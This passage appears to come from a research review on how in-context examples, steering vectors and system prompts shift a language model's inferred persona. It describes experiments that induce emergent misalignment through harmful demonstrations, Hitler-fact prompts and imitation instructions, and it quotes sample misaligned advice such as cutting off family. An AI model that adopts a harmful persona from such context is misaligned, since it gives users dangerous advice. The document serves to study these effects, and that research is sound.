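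The derivation is somewhat rough, because it starts from a power law but ends with a formula that doesn't follow one. In the example above, the persona's answer has a probability of 88% after 49 examples. After 196 examples, a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would give 94%, while the formula gives 99.99%. N^(1−α) is best treated as a convenient way to give later examples less weight.

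### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who thinks that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to say whether it would make each one. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a model couldn't match it by always giving the same answer.

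The researchers mainly tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it between 0 and 128 example questions with answers, laid out as earlier turns of a chat, and then asked a new question. They tested every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaging the model's answers over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. They then fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages for each persona.

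To test the predictions, the researchers left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the constants to the rest and predicted the missing averages. The correlation (r) between predictions and results, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 across the five personas and 0.97 for the switching points. Two other models of similar size gave similar correlations: 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.97 on both measures for Gemma 2 9B.

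The formula also fitted a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with r = 0.98, but this model began to match the personas after only a few examples. The fit was worse (r = 0.87) for traits that the models were already fairly likely to claim, such as an interest in science.

Steering followed the formula only within limits. Its effect on the log odds was roughly linear up to a strength of 3 in either direction for the three malign traits, and up to 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards 50%, even after a long run of examples. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the personas nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may have failed to find the right vector.

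They also found that the steering vector depends on the prompts used to compute it, which their theory doesn't explain. They normally computed the vector from single questions with no examples before them. When they used prompts that already contained examples, the vector pointed in a noticeably different direction and had a weaker effect than a normal vector of the same length. If examples and steering both just moved the activations along one fixed persona direction, that direction shouldn't depend on how many examples came first.

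### Does a good fit show inference?

A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds because, after enough examples, the models gave the persona's answer almost every time, so many of the 725 averages are near 100%. Any curve that starts low, rises at about the right place and levels off will correlate strongly with such data. The researchers gave the averages near 100% less weight when they fitted the constants, but that doesn't make the correlation a harder test. They also left only steering strengths out of the fit, usually with neighbours on both sides, and never the longer prompts. The results therefore don't show whether a model's behaviour over the first ten examples can be used to predict its behaviour after a hundred.

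Averages don't show what happens in a single conversation. If the persona's average probability is 50% after 25 examples, it could be 50% for all 100 sets of examples, or close to 100% for half of them and close to 0% for the rest. A smooth average curve can come from conversations that each switch suddenly at a different point. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data, and compare this to crowds whose combined judgement is better than that of most members.

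The examples were also always consistent with one another, so the experiments didn't test whether counterexamples lower the log odds. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* used the same formula and put the switch to Hitler's identity at about six biographical facts. In that paper, answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant did delay the switch.

A more specific problem is that a model could give the persona's answers without inferring any persona. A psychopath would accept the statements that an ordinary assistant rejects, and vice versa, so a model might learn only to reverse its usual answers. Bigelow and colleagues also asked Llama to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, and gave it examples with the labels systematically swapped. No character was involved, yet the formula still fitted with r = 0.96, although the model needed many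 more examples than it did for the personas. We therefore can't tell from a curve of this shape whether the model has inferred a person or a rule. Reversal is a less natural explanation for traits like an interest in science, but the formula fitted those less well.

The formula also allows only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. In a real conversation, a rude message might be evidence of a cruel character, a tired one or a comic one, and a single yes-or-no probability can't distinguish them. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the idea to free text by tracking a model's beliefs as a path through a space with several dimensions. It reports that probes can predict the model's behaviour in this space and that steering can change the path. It also notes that a simple formula in N would not work for free text, because one passage may carry far more evidence than another.

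### When copying produces the same curve

A sharp rise in accuracy as a prompt gets longer may not mean that the model has inferred anything, and the clearest warning of this comes from a task with no characters in it. Researchers arranged sixteen unrelated words in a four-by-four grid. They didn't show Llama 3.1 8B the grid, only a long random walk through it, in which each word was next to the one before. After about a thousand words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to words that were valid next steps. Its accuracy had risen sharply, and its average activations for the sixteen words had formed a similar grid, so it seemed to have inferred the layout.

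Arditi proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that together follow a rule: if "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk on a grid, every step already seen is valid, so the model can use this rule to make valid predictions without a map of the grid. When Arditi disabled the four heads that contributed most to looking up what came next, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%. Disabling 32 such heads reduced it to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads left it at 85%. The grid in the activations may be a side effect of other heads, which mix each word's activations with those of the word before it. The preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid, and a single round of such mixing was enough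 to turn sixteen random vectors into a recognizable grid.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula to this task. They mixed walks on the grid with walks on a ring of sixteen words, and made the prior depend on the number of bits needed to describe each layout (96 for the grid and 64 for the ring). The fitted prior was lower for the grid, as expected of a reasoner that prefers simple explanations. They argue that copying would work the same way for both layouts.

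Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiments on the model's activations are more informative than the curves. They averaged the difference between the activations on grid walks and on ring walks, then added this vector while the model read a ring walk. Its predictions moved 45% of the way towards those for the grid, whereas random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The vector was much less effective for individual grid steps that never appeared in the ring walk, which suggests that memory of particular steps still mattered. They conclude that the model both copies and infers, and combines the two in its final prediction.

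Word-for-word copying can't explain the persona results, because each question was new and the correct answer was "Yes" only half the time. A looser kind of copying could explain them, in which the model finds the earlier statements most similar to the new one and gives a similar answer. The model would have to associate enjoying manipulation with feeling no guilt, which is already part of representing a trait. But it would not need to represent a person who has the trait, and we wouldn't expect this copying to change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

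Even if a model does infer something, its inference may not follow Bayes's rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this without needing to know a model's prior. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a coin and estimates the chance of heads. It then makes up another 20 flips, adds them to the prompt and estimates again. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian reasoner's average estimate across many repetitions should stay the same. They ran tests of this sort, on simple artificial data, with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models passed when the stretch of invented data was short, but their estimates drifted when it was longer. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

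Those models are old, and the evidence was about a coin rather than a character. But in a conversation, much of what a model reads is text it wrote itself, so a model with this flaw could treat its own earlier replies as new evidence about its character. The experiments of Bigelow and colleagues could not have detected this, because the answers in their prompts came from the datasets and the model answered only the last question.

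## Does narrow evidence change the whole character?

If a model is only copying a pattern, the effect should stay within the subject of the examples, whereas a model that infers a person from them should also show that person's other traits. So after a prompt full of reckless financial advice, we learn more about which is happening by asking about loneliness than by asking another question about money.

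A broad change doesn't prove that the model has inferred a person, though. It may have learned a general rule, such as "be reckless", and applied it to every subject. To distinguish the two, we have to check which answers change. If the model infers a person from evidence of a belief in ghosts, it should become more likely to express a belief in messages from the dead, but its answers about gun control should change little.

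In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless opinions. They took a survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 controversial statements, and grouped together statements on which people's opinions tended to be related, which gave nine groups. They then told a model one respondent's demographic details and opinion on a single statement, and had it rate the other statements as that person. With demographic details alone, ChatGPT's answers were off by an average of 1.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding an opinion on a statement from the same group reduced the error to 1.34, but adding one from a different group reduced it only to 1.67. Three other models showed the same contrast.

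Copying by similarity would also produce much of this result. The improvement was large for ghosts, where the statements resemble one another. A single opinion on a partisan issue hardly helped three of the four models, even without demographic details, although party politics is the obvious example of opinions that go together. The prompt also told the models to role-play a real person.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that one trait brings others with it when they go together in the training text. The researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent who wrote it. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others nearly always used the false one. In another version, each agent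 was truthful about a different set of operators. The networks had to be trained on data containing a group of generally truthful agents before they reliably extended a new agent's truthfulness to operators they had never seen that agent use.

Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real chatbot is weaker. Twenty correct answers in the prompt made Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, more truthful on unrelated questions, while ten did not. But many of the questions rest on a false assumption, and they point out that "no" is often the right answer to these, so the model could have just learned to say no.

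### Harmless facts about Hitler

The biographical experiment by Berczi, Kim and colleagues is a more demanding test because its examples contain no opinions. The researchers varied the number of facts about Hitler in the context and asked one of ten questions, each in a separate conversation. Five questions were about the model's name, birthplace, mother's name, father's name and year of birth. The other five were open questions that researchers often use to detect misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. For each number of facts, they asked every question 20 times, which gave 100 identity answers and 100 open answers. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the open answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (well aligned).

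Llama 3.3 70B switched to Hitler's identity at about six facts, and its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 at the same point. With 32 facts, the score was between 20 and 30. The two changes should happen together if both depend on one inferred identity. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, but more weakly. It identified as Hitler at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

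The facts contain nothing a model could copy into an answer about gender roles. But the five open questions are "unrelated" only to the facts in the prompt, and several are especially likely to bring out Hitler's views. When Berczi and colleagues asked Llama a wider set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science, ethics and AI, the average score fell only from about 91 to 74. Answers about AI and society changed least. So the first figures exaggerate how much of the character changed. Still, this unevenness fits an inferred person better than a general rule to be harmful, because such a rule would also apply to AI, whereas a model playing Hitler has no views of his on AI to draw on.

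### Two characters in one context

The researchers then put two kinds of exchange into the same context. In half of them, the answers were facts about Hitler, with a tag at the start and end. In the other half, the answers had no tags and were what an ordinary AI would say, such as that it had no birthplace. Llama identified as Hitler almost every time when the final question had tags, but answered much like the ordinary assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the AI's answers reversed the result, so the tags caused the difference.

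This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the model combines all the evidence into one set of odds about one speaker. If it did, the two kinds of exchange should have partly cancelled out, whatever the format of the last question. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a separate posterior for each format. It could also be inferring two speakers and using the tags to tell which of them is answering. But attention that gives more weight to earlier exchanges in the same format as the question would have the same effect, without any belief about speakers.

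A meaningful cue can have the same effect as a tag. In the *Terminator* films, the machine sent to 1984 is a killer and the one sent to 1995 is a protector. With 32 examples and the year 1984, Llama gave evil answers about 30% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so about 44% of the time after a single example, eventually reaching 70 to 79%. With the year 1995, both models stayed between 2 and 8%. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than Llama to the Terminator persona but less susceptible to the Hitler one, so neither model is consistently more suggestible.

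Contrary examples can also weaken a persona that comes from training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts about Hitler, saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, and filled each copy's context with ordinary AI answers as contrary examples. After two passes, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary examples restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the same examples restored only 14%.

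Ordinary addition in log odds predicts roughly the same result, even if the persona hadn't hardened. Rates of 71% and 99% correspond to log odds of 0.9 and 4.6. If the contrary examples subtract 3 in both cases, the first rate falls to 11% and the second only to 83%, although the evidence has the same weight. This comparison is rough, because the researchers measured recovery in alignment and not in identity, and because a hundred answers can't distinguish 99% from, say, 97%, which makes the higher log odds uncertain.

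In the copies from the first two epochs, however, the first four to eight AI answers made the model *more* likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data, so at first the format was stronger evidence for Hitler than the content was against him.

They also fine-tuned a model to identify as Hitler only when a tag was present. AI answers with the tag reduced its identification as Hitler from 60% to zero, while AI answers without the tag raised it to 72%. Separate posteriors would explain why the untagged answers didn't reduce identification, but not why they increased it. With about a hundred answers in each condition, the 12-point rise could be chance.

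### Characters that did not appear

Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the context. This is surprising because all three lists come from earlier work on fine-tuning, in which, as Sturgeon and colleagues recount, a model trained on archaic bird names took on the character of someone living in the 1800s.

Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in context work only when they point to a coherent character that is common in the training text. That can't be the whole explanation for the bird names, since nineteenth-century writers are common there too. Likelihood ratios offer another possible explanation. Suppose Hitler would give each biographical answer with probability 1/2, and an assistant with unrelated quirks would give it with probability 1/20. Each fact then multiplies the odds by ten, and ten facts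 can overcome a prior of one in a billion. But the single rule "use old names for birds" predicts the bird names just as well as a Victorian speaker does, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and ninety examples don't change the odds. This doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the same data does produce a character, and it counts against the researchers' view that training and context simply add to the same log odds.

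Hitler is also an unusually easy case. Sturgeon and colleagues applied the method to their fifteen historical personas, using the same Llama model. On average, the model took on the persona's identity 10% of the time after 6 facts, 25% after 10 and 50% after 32. The rate varied widely, from 80 to 100% for the more famous characters to 0% for more obscure ones. (Five of the fifteen were invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, with no famous biography to recognize.) Answers to open questions changed less than identity did. After 32 facts, they scored 30 out of 100 for how far they were in character, up from 5 with no facts.

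Another of their controls casts doubt on how specific the inference is. With a persona's own facts in the context, Llama's internal truth scores shifted by 0.88 toward falsehoods that persona would have believed, relative to falsehoods it would have rejected. The shift was still 0.67 with a random mixture of facts about the other fourteen personas, and 0.33 with ordinary encyclopedia facts. Most of the shift in Llama therefore didn't depend on recognizing a particular person, and may reflect only an inference that the speaker lived in the past. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced the shift.

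### From bad advice to bad character

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour caused by narrow harmful examples. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in the prompt can also cause it. They gave models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) examples of harmful behaviour in a narrow domain, then asked harmless questions about something else. With sixteen examples, 1 to 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. In some cases, two examples were enough to cause misaligned answers. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent the effect.

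Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between being safe and following the context, both of which training rewards. When they tested this explanation, telling the models to prioritize safety reduced the misalignment, and telling them to prioritize the context increased it.

The explanation doesn't mention a persona, but the test can't rule one out. On the persona hypothesis, an instruction to put safety first is evidence that the model is a careful assistant, because a developer would write it for one. An instruction to follow the context tells the model to treat the examples as evidence about itself. Both accounts therefore predict both results. They differ on why a model that follows a context full of bad advice on one subject should also give bad advice on another, and the instructions don't address that question.

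### The same advice, framed differently

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, noticed that earlier prompts of this kind both showed the model harmful answers and laid them out as a series of prompts and responses, ending with an empty response for the model to fill in. To separate the content from the format, they kept the harmful answers word for word and changed only their presentation. In the demonstration condition, each answer followed its original question. In the document condition, the same answers appeared in the same order, without the questions, as excerpts for the model to consult.

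The experiment used ten separate sets of eight answers for each of two domains, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions after each set, and another model scored the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Demonstrations produced misaligned replies 30.6% of the time for finance and 32.3% for sports, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% for documents. All ten sets in each domain showed the gap, and human raters who didn't know the conditions found much the same difference.

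The harm spread beyond its subject. When the researchers excluded every question that touched on money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people, 35 questions remained, and the rates on these were nearly as high, at 28.6% and 31.4% after demonstrations. One of these questions was about feeling isolated after a move abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home to force immersion. After the documents, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

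To find out which part of the presentation mattered, Liu and colleagues put one set of eight financial answers into eight formats and collected 128 replies for each:

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with an empty slot for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without a header | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
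| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout did not cause misalignment by itself, since adding a label was enough to remove its effect. The instruction to imitate greatly increased misalignment, even when the examples were documents. But with safe documents of the same length in place of the harmful ones, the same instruction produced no misaligned replies. A written description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, produced misaligned replies 69% of the time in the finance version and 42% in the sports version, about as often as the harmful documents with the instruction.

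The developer can also supply the label. When a user message contained the harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, 40 to 56% of Gemini's replies were misaligned. When a system message described the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in each of the four versions were misaligned. Liu and colleagues didn't try attacks designed to get around that message.

In another experiment, bad advice mostly stayed in its domain. The researchers built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents, from which a search system retrieved eight for each question. When told to continue the behaviour in the retrieved financial documents, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of financial questions, compared with 1.0% when the prompt presented the documents as evidence. On the broad questions, only 4.5% of the coherent replies were misaligned, which was not statistically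 significantly different from zero. Only about a quarter of the retrieved financial documents were harmful, so the evidence for a reckless author was mixed. In a smaller check with sports documents, nearly half of which were harmful, 11 of 22 coherent replies to the broad questions were misaligned.

### Who wrote the earlier answers?

If character is an inference about the speaker, harmful answers should count most when the model itself appears to have given them. A log inside a user's message is a poor test, because the whole message comes from the user. Liu and colleagues therefore built real conversation histories. In one version, the harmful answers were the assistant's own earlier turns. In the other, the assistant had called a tool (an outside program, such as a search engine) and the tool had returned the same text. The last user message either asked an ordinary question or also told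 the model to continue the earlier "response pattern, style, attitude, and decision rule". Each figure below is the share of misaligned replies out of 105:

| Model and domain | Assistant's turns, no instruction | Assistant's turns, told to continue | Tool outputs, no instruction | Tool outputs, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
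| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Without the instruction, the apparent author made almost no difference. Both models behaved nearly as well as before after eight reckless answers in the assistant's own turns, the opposite of what we would expect from the authorship account. With the instruction, Gemini continued the harmful pattern whoever had produced it, while Grok continued it only from the assistant's turns. The difference in Grok was large but fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.094 for finance and 0.063 for sports).

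The true rates after the instruction are probably higher than the table shows. A human rater checked eleven of Gemini's replies to the instruction and found all of them misaligned, but the scoring model had flagged only two. The rater agreed that the sampled replies without the instruction were fine.

### Inference or a request to continue?

These results are easier to interpret if we separate two things a model has to work out: what sort of character wrote the examples, and whether the next reply should come from that character. Let h be the probability, as the model in effect treats it, that the next reply should come from the same character. Then

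P(harmful reply) = h × P(harmful reply | author of the examples) + (1 − h) × P(harmful reply | Assistant)

Suppose the Assistant never gives a harmful reply and the author of the financial answers gives one 68% of the time, the rate in the document condition with the instruction. Then h is 0 for plain documents, 0.06 for the log and 0.55 for the demonstrations. These values only restate the results, but they show that a model could recognize the reckless author equally well in every condition and still speak as that author in only some of them.

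On the authorship reading, h depends on who appears to have written the examples. This explains why labelling them as other people's cases removes the effect, and why Grok ignores tool outputs. It doesn't explain why Gemini does as it is told with documents it plainly didn't write, or why the assistant's own turns have so little effect without an instruction.

On the other reading, h depends on whether the model is asked for more of the same. The instruction makes that request explicit, and an empty slot after eight answers implies it. This reading accounts for most of the results, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following predicts the main pattern. It also makes some of the breadth unsurprising, because a model told to keep up an "attitude" and a "decision rule" has been explicitly asked to apply them to new subjects. The 68% is therefore good evidence that Gemini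 can extract a general attitude from eight pieces of financial advice, but poor evidence that it adopts one without being asked.

The results from plain demonstrations are harder to explain away. Nobody told the model to be reckless about anything but money, yet roughly 30% of its replies on other subjects were misaligned. If the empty slot is a request, it is vague, and a model could satisfy it by giving bad financial advice and sensible advice about moving abroad. Gemini often generalized instead, which is consistent with its having inferred either a reckless adviser or a general rule to be reckless. None of these experiments tested whether the model also acquired traits that tend to accompany recklessness in people but aren't reckless or harmful in themselves.

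The facts about Hitler seem to change a model's character with less instruction than the assistant's reckless turns do. The facts changed Llama's identity without any instruction to continue, whereas the reckless turns barely affected Gemini or Grok. A first-person answer about one's birthplace is direct evidence of who is speaking, while an ordinary assistant can give bad advice by mistake. But the experiments used different models and formats, so we can't attribute the contrast to the content alone.

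A reader tried to repeat the experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* with all the questions and answers in a single user message. In one reply, Llama described "the individual in question" in the third person and placed that person in Germany or Austria in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, so it had made the inference without adopting the identity. In their own early tests, Berczi and colleagues found that the model showed awareness of imitating someone in some replies, speaking in either the first or the third person, but not in others.

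### Models and doses

The effect of framing varies between models. In Grok 4.1, 10.9% of replies were misaligned after demonstrations of bad financial advice, and none were after documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap between the two with false beliefs (6.2% against zero) and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in any condition. But Liu and colleagues collected only 32 replies per condition from those three, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, as high as Grok's. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

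A model without a gap may have a much stronger prior in favour of the Assistant, or it may have learned to treat a run of bad answers as a trick. The number of examples could help to distinguish these explanations, because a strong prior should eventually give way as evidence accumulates. In Gemini, more evidence had the opposite effect:

| Financial demonstrations | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
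| Misaligned replies (coherent ones only) | 40.6% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 7.8% |

A formula in which each consistent example raises the persona's log odds cannot produce this decline. Refusals became more common as the prompt grew longer, so perhaps the model infers a reckless adviser from two reckless answers but an attack from sixty-four. That would still be inference from the prompt, but about the user's purpose as well as the speaker's character. The result comes from a single set of examples, and the researchers warn that the choice of examples or the length of the prompt could explain it.

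They also looked for the effect inside an open model, gpt-oss-20B, and found a direction in its activations that was strongly active only when harmful content and an instruction to continue occurred together. The direction carried over from finance to sports and to new questions. Subtracting it reduced misaligned replies from 20% to between 12 and 19%, no more than subtracting random vectors did. Adding it also reduced misaligned replies, when it should have increased them if it caused the behaviour. The direction indicates which condition the model is in, but there is no evidence that it causes the behaviour.

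### Can a model tell what it wrote?

The authorship account assumes that a model keeps track of which words are its own. It could do this by using the chat format, which marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's, or by recognizing its own writing style. The difference matters because researchers wrote or borrowed the harmful answers in these histories and then attributed them to the assistant.

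*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tests the first ability with a multiple-choice question that asks whether the AI assistant, the user or the system wrote the previous message. A model passes if it answers "you" for its own messages at least ten percentage points more often than for anyone else's. Seven of 25 models passed. A model might use the turn markers without being able to report on them, so failing doesn't prove that authorship has no influence on its behaviour. But the result makes it risky to assume that a model treats an assistant turn as its own words.

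Questions about style give unreliable answers too. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro read a programming session written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and confidently claimed the work as its own because the session ended with a successful test. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied having written some earlier messages, but partly because they contained a stray formatting tag.

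*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) is more favourable to the idea and argues that post-trained models recognize their own generations and react to them. Unlike an ordinary conversation, its detection test included a warning in the system prompt that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the start of the model's reply. The prompt also listed the signs to look for.

If models can recognize assistant turns they didn't write, that could explain why eight reckless turns had so little effect on Gemini and Grok. A model would be right to give forged turns little weight as evidence about itself. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask the models who had written the answers, or compare the borrowed answers with reckless ones that the same model had produced.

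## Does a system prompt set the same internal variable as examples do?

Developers usually give a model its character by writing a system prompt, such as "You are a patient tutor who never gives away the answer," and rarely by showing it dozens of examples. If a model infers its character from its whole context, this prompt should have the same kind of effect as a long run of patient replies, and both should change the same internal variable.

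A system prompt could be a command, which the model follows because post-training trained it to follow text in that position. It could change the model's prior, making a character such as a tutor more probable before the conversation starts. Or it could be one more piece of evidence about who is speaking, which the model combines with everything that comes later.

These readings differ most when the conversation contradicts the prompt. Suppose the log odds of a formal character start at zero, and a prompt asking for a formal manner adds 4. Every later assistant turn is casual and subtracts 0.5. If the prompt is evidence, the log odds return to zero after eight casual turns and fall to −6 after twenty, when the model is almost certain to be casual. If the prompt is a command, the model should stay formal through any number of casual turns, until someone with the authority to change the instruction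 does so.

A change of prior predicts the same numbers as evidence, because it also adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, derive a formula for tasks in which the two are mixed together. After enough examples, the error in the model's prediction is at most

β × e^(−α × N) + the model's own approximation error

N is the number of examples, and α depends on how well each one separates the right task from its closest alternative. β includes both the prior and the instruction and doesn't grow with N, so enough examples can outweigh any single instruction. This holds even for an instruction the model never saw paired with the task in training, such as "revert" from a speaker of Indian English who means "reply". The proof then needs an extra assumption about how the model treats unfamiliar instructions. Repeating one instruction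 before every example adds no evidence, but differently worded instructions each add some. The same comparison would be a useful test for personas. If a system prompt is evidence, ten independent descriptions of a character should count for more than one description repeated ten times.

A prompt can also change how a model treats later evidence. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini stopped continuing harmful answers when a system message described them as untrusted evidence. In Bayesian terms, the message could have reduced the weight of each harmful answer rather than only adding a constant. It is equally possible that Gemini was just following an instruction.

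### Persona vectors

To find out what a system prompt changes inside a model, researchers need a way to measure a trait in the activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one in 2025, the persona vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reused their procedure, which for flattery goes roughly like this:

1. A language model writes five system prompts that encourage flattery, five that discourage it, and 20 questions likely to bring it out.
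2. The model under study answers every question ten times under every prompt, which gives 1,000 answers on each side.
3. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't match their prompt.
4. The researchers average the activations at one layer over all the remaining answers on each side.
5. They subtract the average without flattery from the average with it.

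Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without. The persona vector would be the difference, (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) would be three quarters of the way from plain to flattering, and its second number would make no difference. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so for them *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces the system prompts with descriptions of a character called Alex and has the model continue the text.

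*Neural Transparency* (2025) checked such readings against system prompts. A language model wrote five prompts for each of five levels of a trait, and the persona score rose linearly with the level. This shows that the score tracks how strongly a prompt specifies a trait, but not how well it predicts what the model then writes. The closest measurement for in-context examples comes from Yan and colleagues, who found that the weight on a persona rose with the log odds of an in-character answer. But their vectors came from lists of first-person statements, so the two results don't show that system prompts and examples move the activations in the same direction. Bigelow and colleagues found that a steering vector changes direction when the prompts used to compute it already contain examples, which suggests that the two directions are not exactly the same.

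Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a system prompt changes a model's activations. They took an answer that a model had written under a trait prompt, ran the model over the same words with and without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some words and almost zero at others. Ordinary steering imitates a prompt poorly because it adds the same vector at every word. The researchers then trained a steering method that adds one direction per layer but recalculates its strength at each word from the activations there.

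The comparison covered three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts), with the steering adjusted until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary steering at one layer scored 30 out of 100 for the trait, while a system prompt and the replacement both scored 96. For sycophancy in a smaller Llama model, the replacement produced activations from layer 10 onwards that were closer to those under a given prompt than a differently worded sycophancy prompt did.

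This is fairly good evidence that system prompts for at least these three traits act through something simple. The model's belief about its character could still be constant even though the strength varies, since a flatterer and an honest adviser would write many of the same words. But one direction per layer could not reproduce the effect of several instructions about format. The researchers also trained a separate direction for each trait to imitate a prompt, and they didn't test whether examples act through the same directions.

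Persona vectors also depend on context more than one would expect of a general character variable. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) extracted 36 vectors from prompts designed to bring out a style and used them to steer summaries and emails, where the traits were much weaker. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent.

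### How far can a prompt move a trait?

A model that already agrees with most kind statements can't become much kinder, so the size of a change alone isn't a fair measure of how well a prompt steers the model. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore divides the change by the distance between the two most extreme profiles of answers. The resulting index runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the prompt moves the model the wrong way. *The Pragmatic Persona* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurements of this kind have found some dimensions of a persona that are hard to change by prompting, because the pretraining data fixes them too firmly.

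The effect of steering also varies by trait and by model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering increased it from a lower level, and intractable if steering had little effect or the procedure produced no usable vector. In Qwen3 8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 were natural. All nine traits of a good task-performing agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

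The natural traits are weaker evidence of a fixed character than they seem. They scored at least 70 out of 100 before steering, and the researchers only tried to increase them, so these results don't show how hard the traits would be to remove.

The trait "evil" is more informative. When the system prompt contained the word, gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers, so the researchers had none to average. They took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original. The original model then showed the trait, although its written reasoning still contained some refusals. It could therefore represent the character even though the prompt didn't bring it out. On the evidence reading, one sentence was too weak to overcome a very low prior. The refusals fit more naturally with the command reading, in which the model understood the request and declined it.

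In other cases, a prompt changes the model, but not enough. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes this to post-training, which creates a strong prior towards an articulate, accommodating assistant. Its method compares the model's next-token scores under the target prompt with those under a default prompt, then amplifies the difference. In one test of whether models refuse requests outside their assigned role, this raised refusals by up to 45 percentage points. The method treats a prompt's influence as a quantity one can increase, much as a Bayesian would give a piece of evidence more weight.

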